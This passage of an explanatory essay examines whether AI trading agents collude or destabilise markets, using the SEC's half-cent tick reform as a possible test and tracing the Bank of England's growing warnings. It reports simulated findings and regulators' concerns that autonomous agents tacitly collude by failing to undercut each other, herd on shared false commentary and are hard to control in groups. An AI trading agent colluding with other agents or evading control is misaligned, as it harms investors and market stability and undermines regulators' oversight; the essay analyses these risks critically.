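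Real prices can match a simulated pattern without algorithms being the cause. Petrol prices in many countries rise quickly when the price of oil rises and fall slowly when it falls, much like the simulated quotes, but economists documented this in the 1990s, long before stations used such software.

### The half-cent tick

A change in American rules could allow a more direct test of the learning model. In September 2024 the SEC adopted a minimum price step of half a cent for shares priced at a dollar or more with an average quoted spread of at most 1.5 cents. Other shares keep the one-cent step. The SEC later postponed the start from November 2025 to November 2026, so any data are at most about a month old.

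Suppose the spread on a share is stuck at one cent because prices move in one-cent steps. A market maker then earns half a cent on each trade, loses 0.2 cents to informed traders and keeps 0.3. If the step were cut to half a cent, a market maker quoting a half-cent spread would earn 0.25 cents and keep 0.05, so competition should narrow the spread to half a cent. In the simulations, however, a smaller step reliably narrowed the spread only when the programs also experimented more.

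Shares with average spreads just below and just above 1.5 cents should be similar in most other ways, so researchers can compare them. If spreads stay at one cent where market makers could profitably quote less, the programs are failing to undercut each other, though the cause would still be unclear. Learning would be the more likely cause if spreads narrowed suddenly, firm by firm, as firms retrained their programs. Regulators could check this because they can see which firm posted each quote.

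The same reform complicates matters by also lowering the maximum fee that exchanges may charge for trading against a quote, from 0.3 cents a share to 0.1. The lower cap applies to all shares but matters most when the spread is small. Spreads narrowed when the United States moved from sixteenths of a dollar to cents in 2001, but that change is not much of a guide because people still set many of the quotes.

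The earlier experiment, which widened the step to five cents for smaller companies, tested how algorithms affect research and not whether they undercut.

### The Bank of England's warning

Regulators have begun to treat the simulated results as a reason to prepare. Hall gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" on 11 November 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall thinks autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

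Hall's concern has grown over time. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) explored how firms' use of AI might endanger financial stability, but he described his worries as personal and largely hypothetical (*Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was warning that firms were deploying AI in trading (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*).

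Almost all the evidence that trading agents collude still comes from simulations. In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) presented the results of work with Dou on the informed traders that hold back. No one has yet shown programs colluding over a share price in a real market.

Volatility is a better-founded worry, because traders who follow similar strategies already cause it without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. Some of them cut their positions, which contributed to a rise in French bond yields, according to the Bank's market contacts, though the effect on other markets was limited. The Bank adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

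The Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen if many agents responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This is the same danger as in the experiments with shared false commentary. Its size in real markets depends on how many traders use such agents and how many others would trade against them.

The 2010 flash crash is real evidence about liquidity, but it suggests that fast traders' small position limits are more of a danger than autonomy. Breeden has mentioned switches that would halt trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. A five-second pause helped then, in 2010, but a longer halt would also stop the traders who might buy at the low price.

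The Bank of England will test for herding that could deepen a fall in prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If these tests are simulations, the same doubts apply, and the results will depend on which traders the Bank includes. Hall argued in 2024 that firms should test trading models extensively against one another before using them. Firms keep their programs secret from rivals, so a regulator may be the only one able to test the real programs together.
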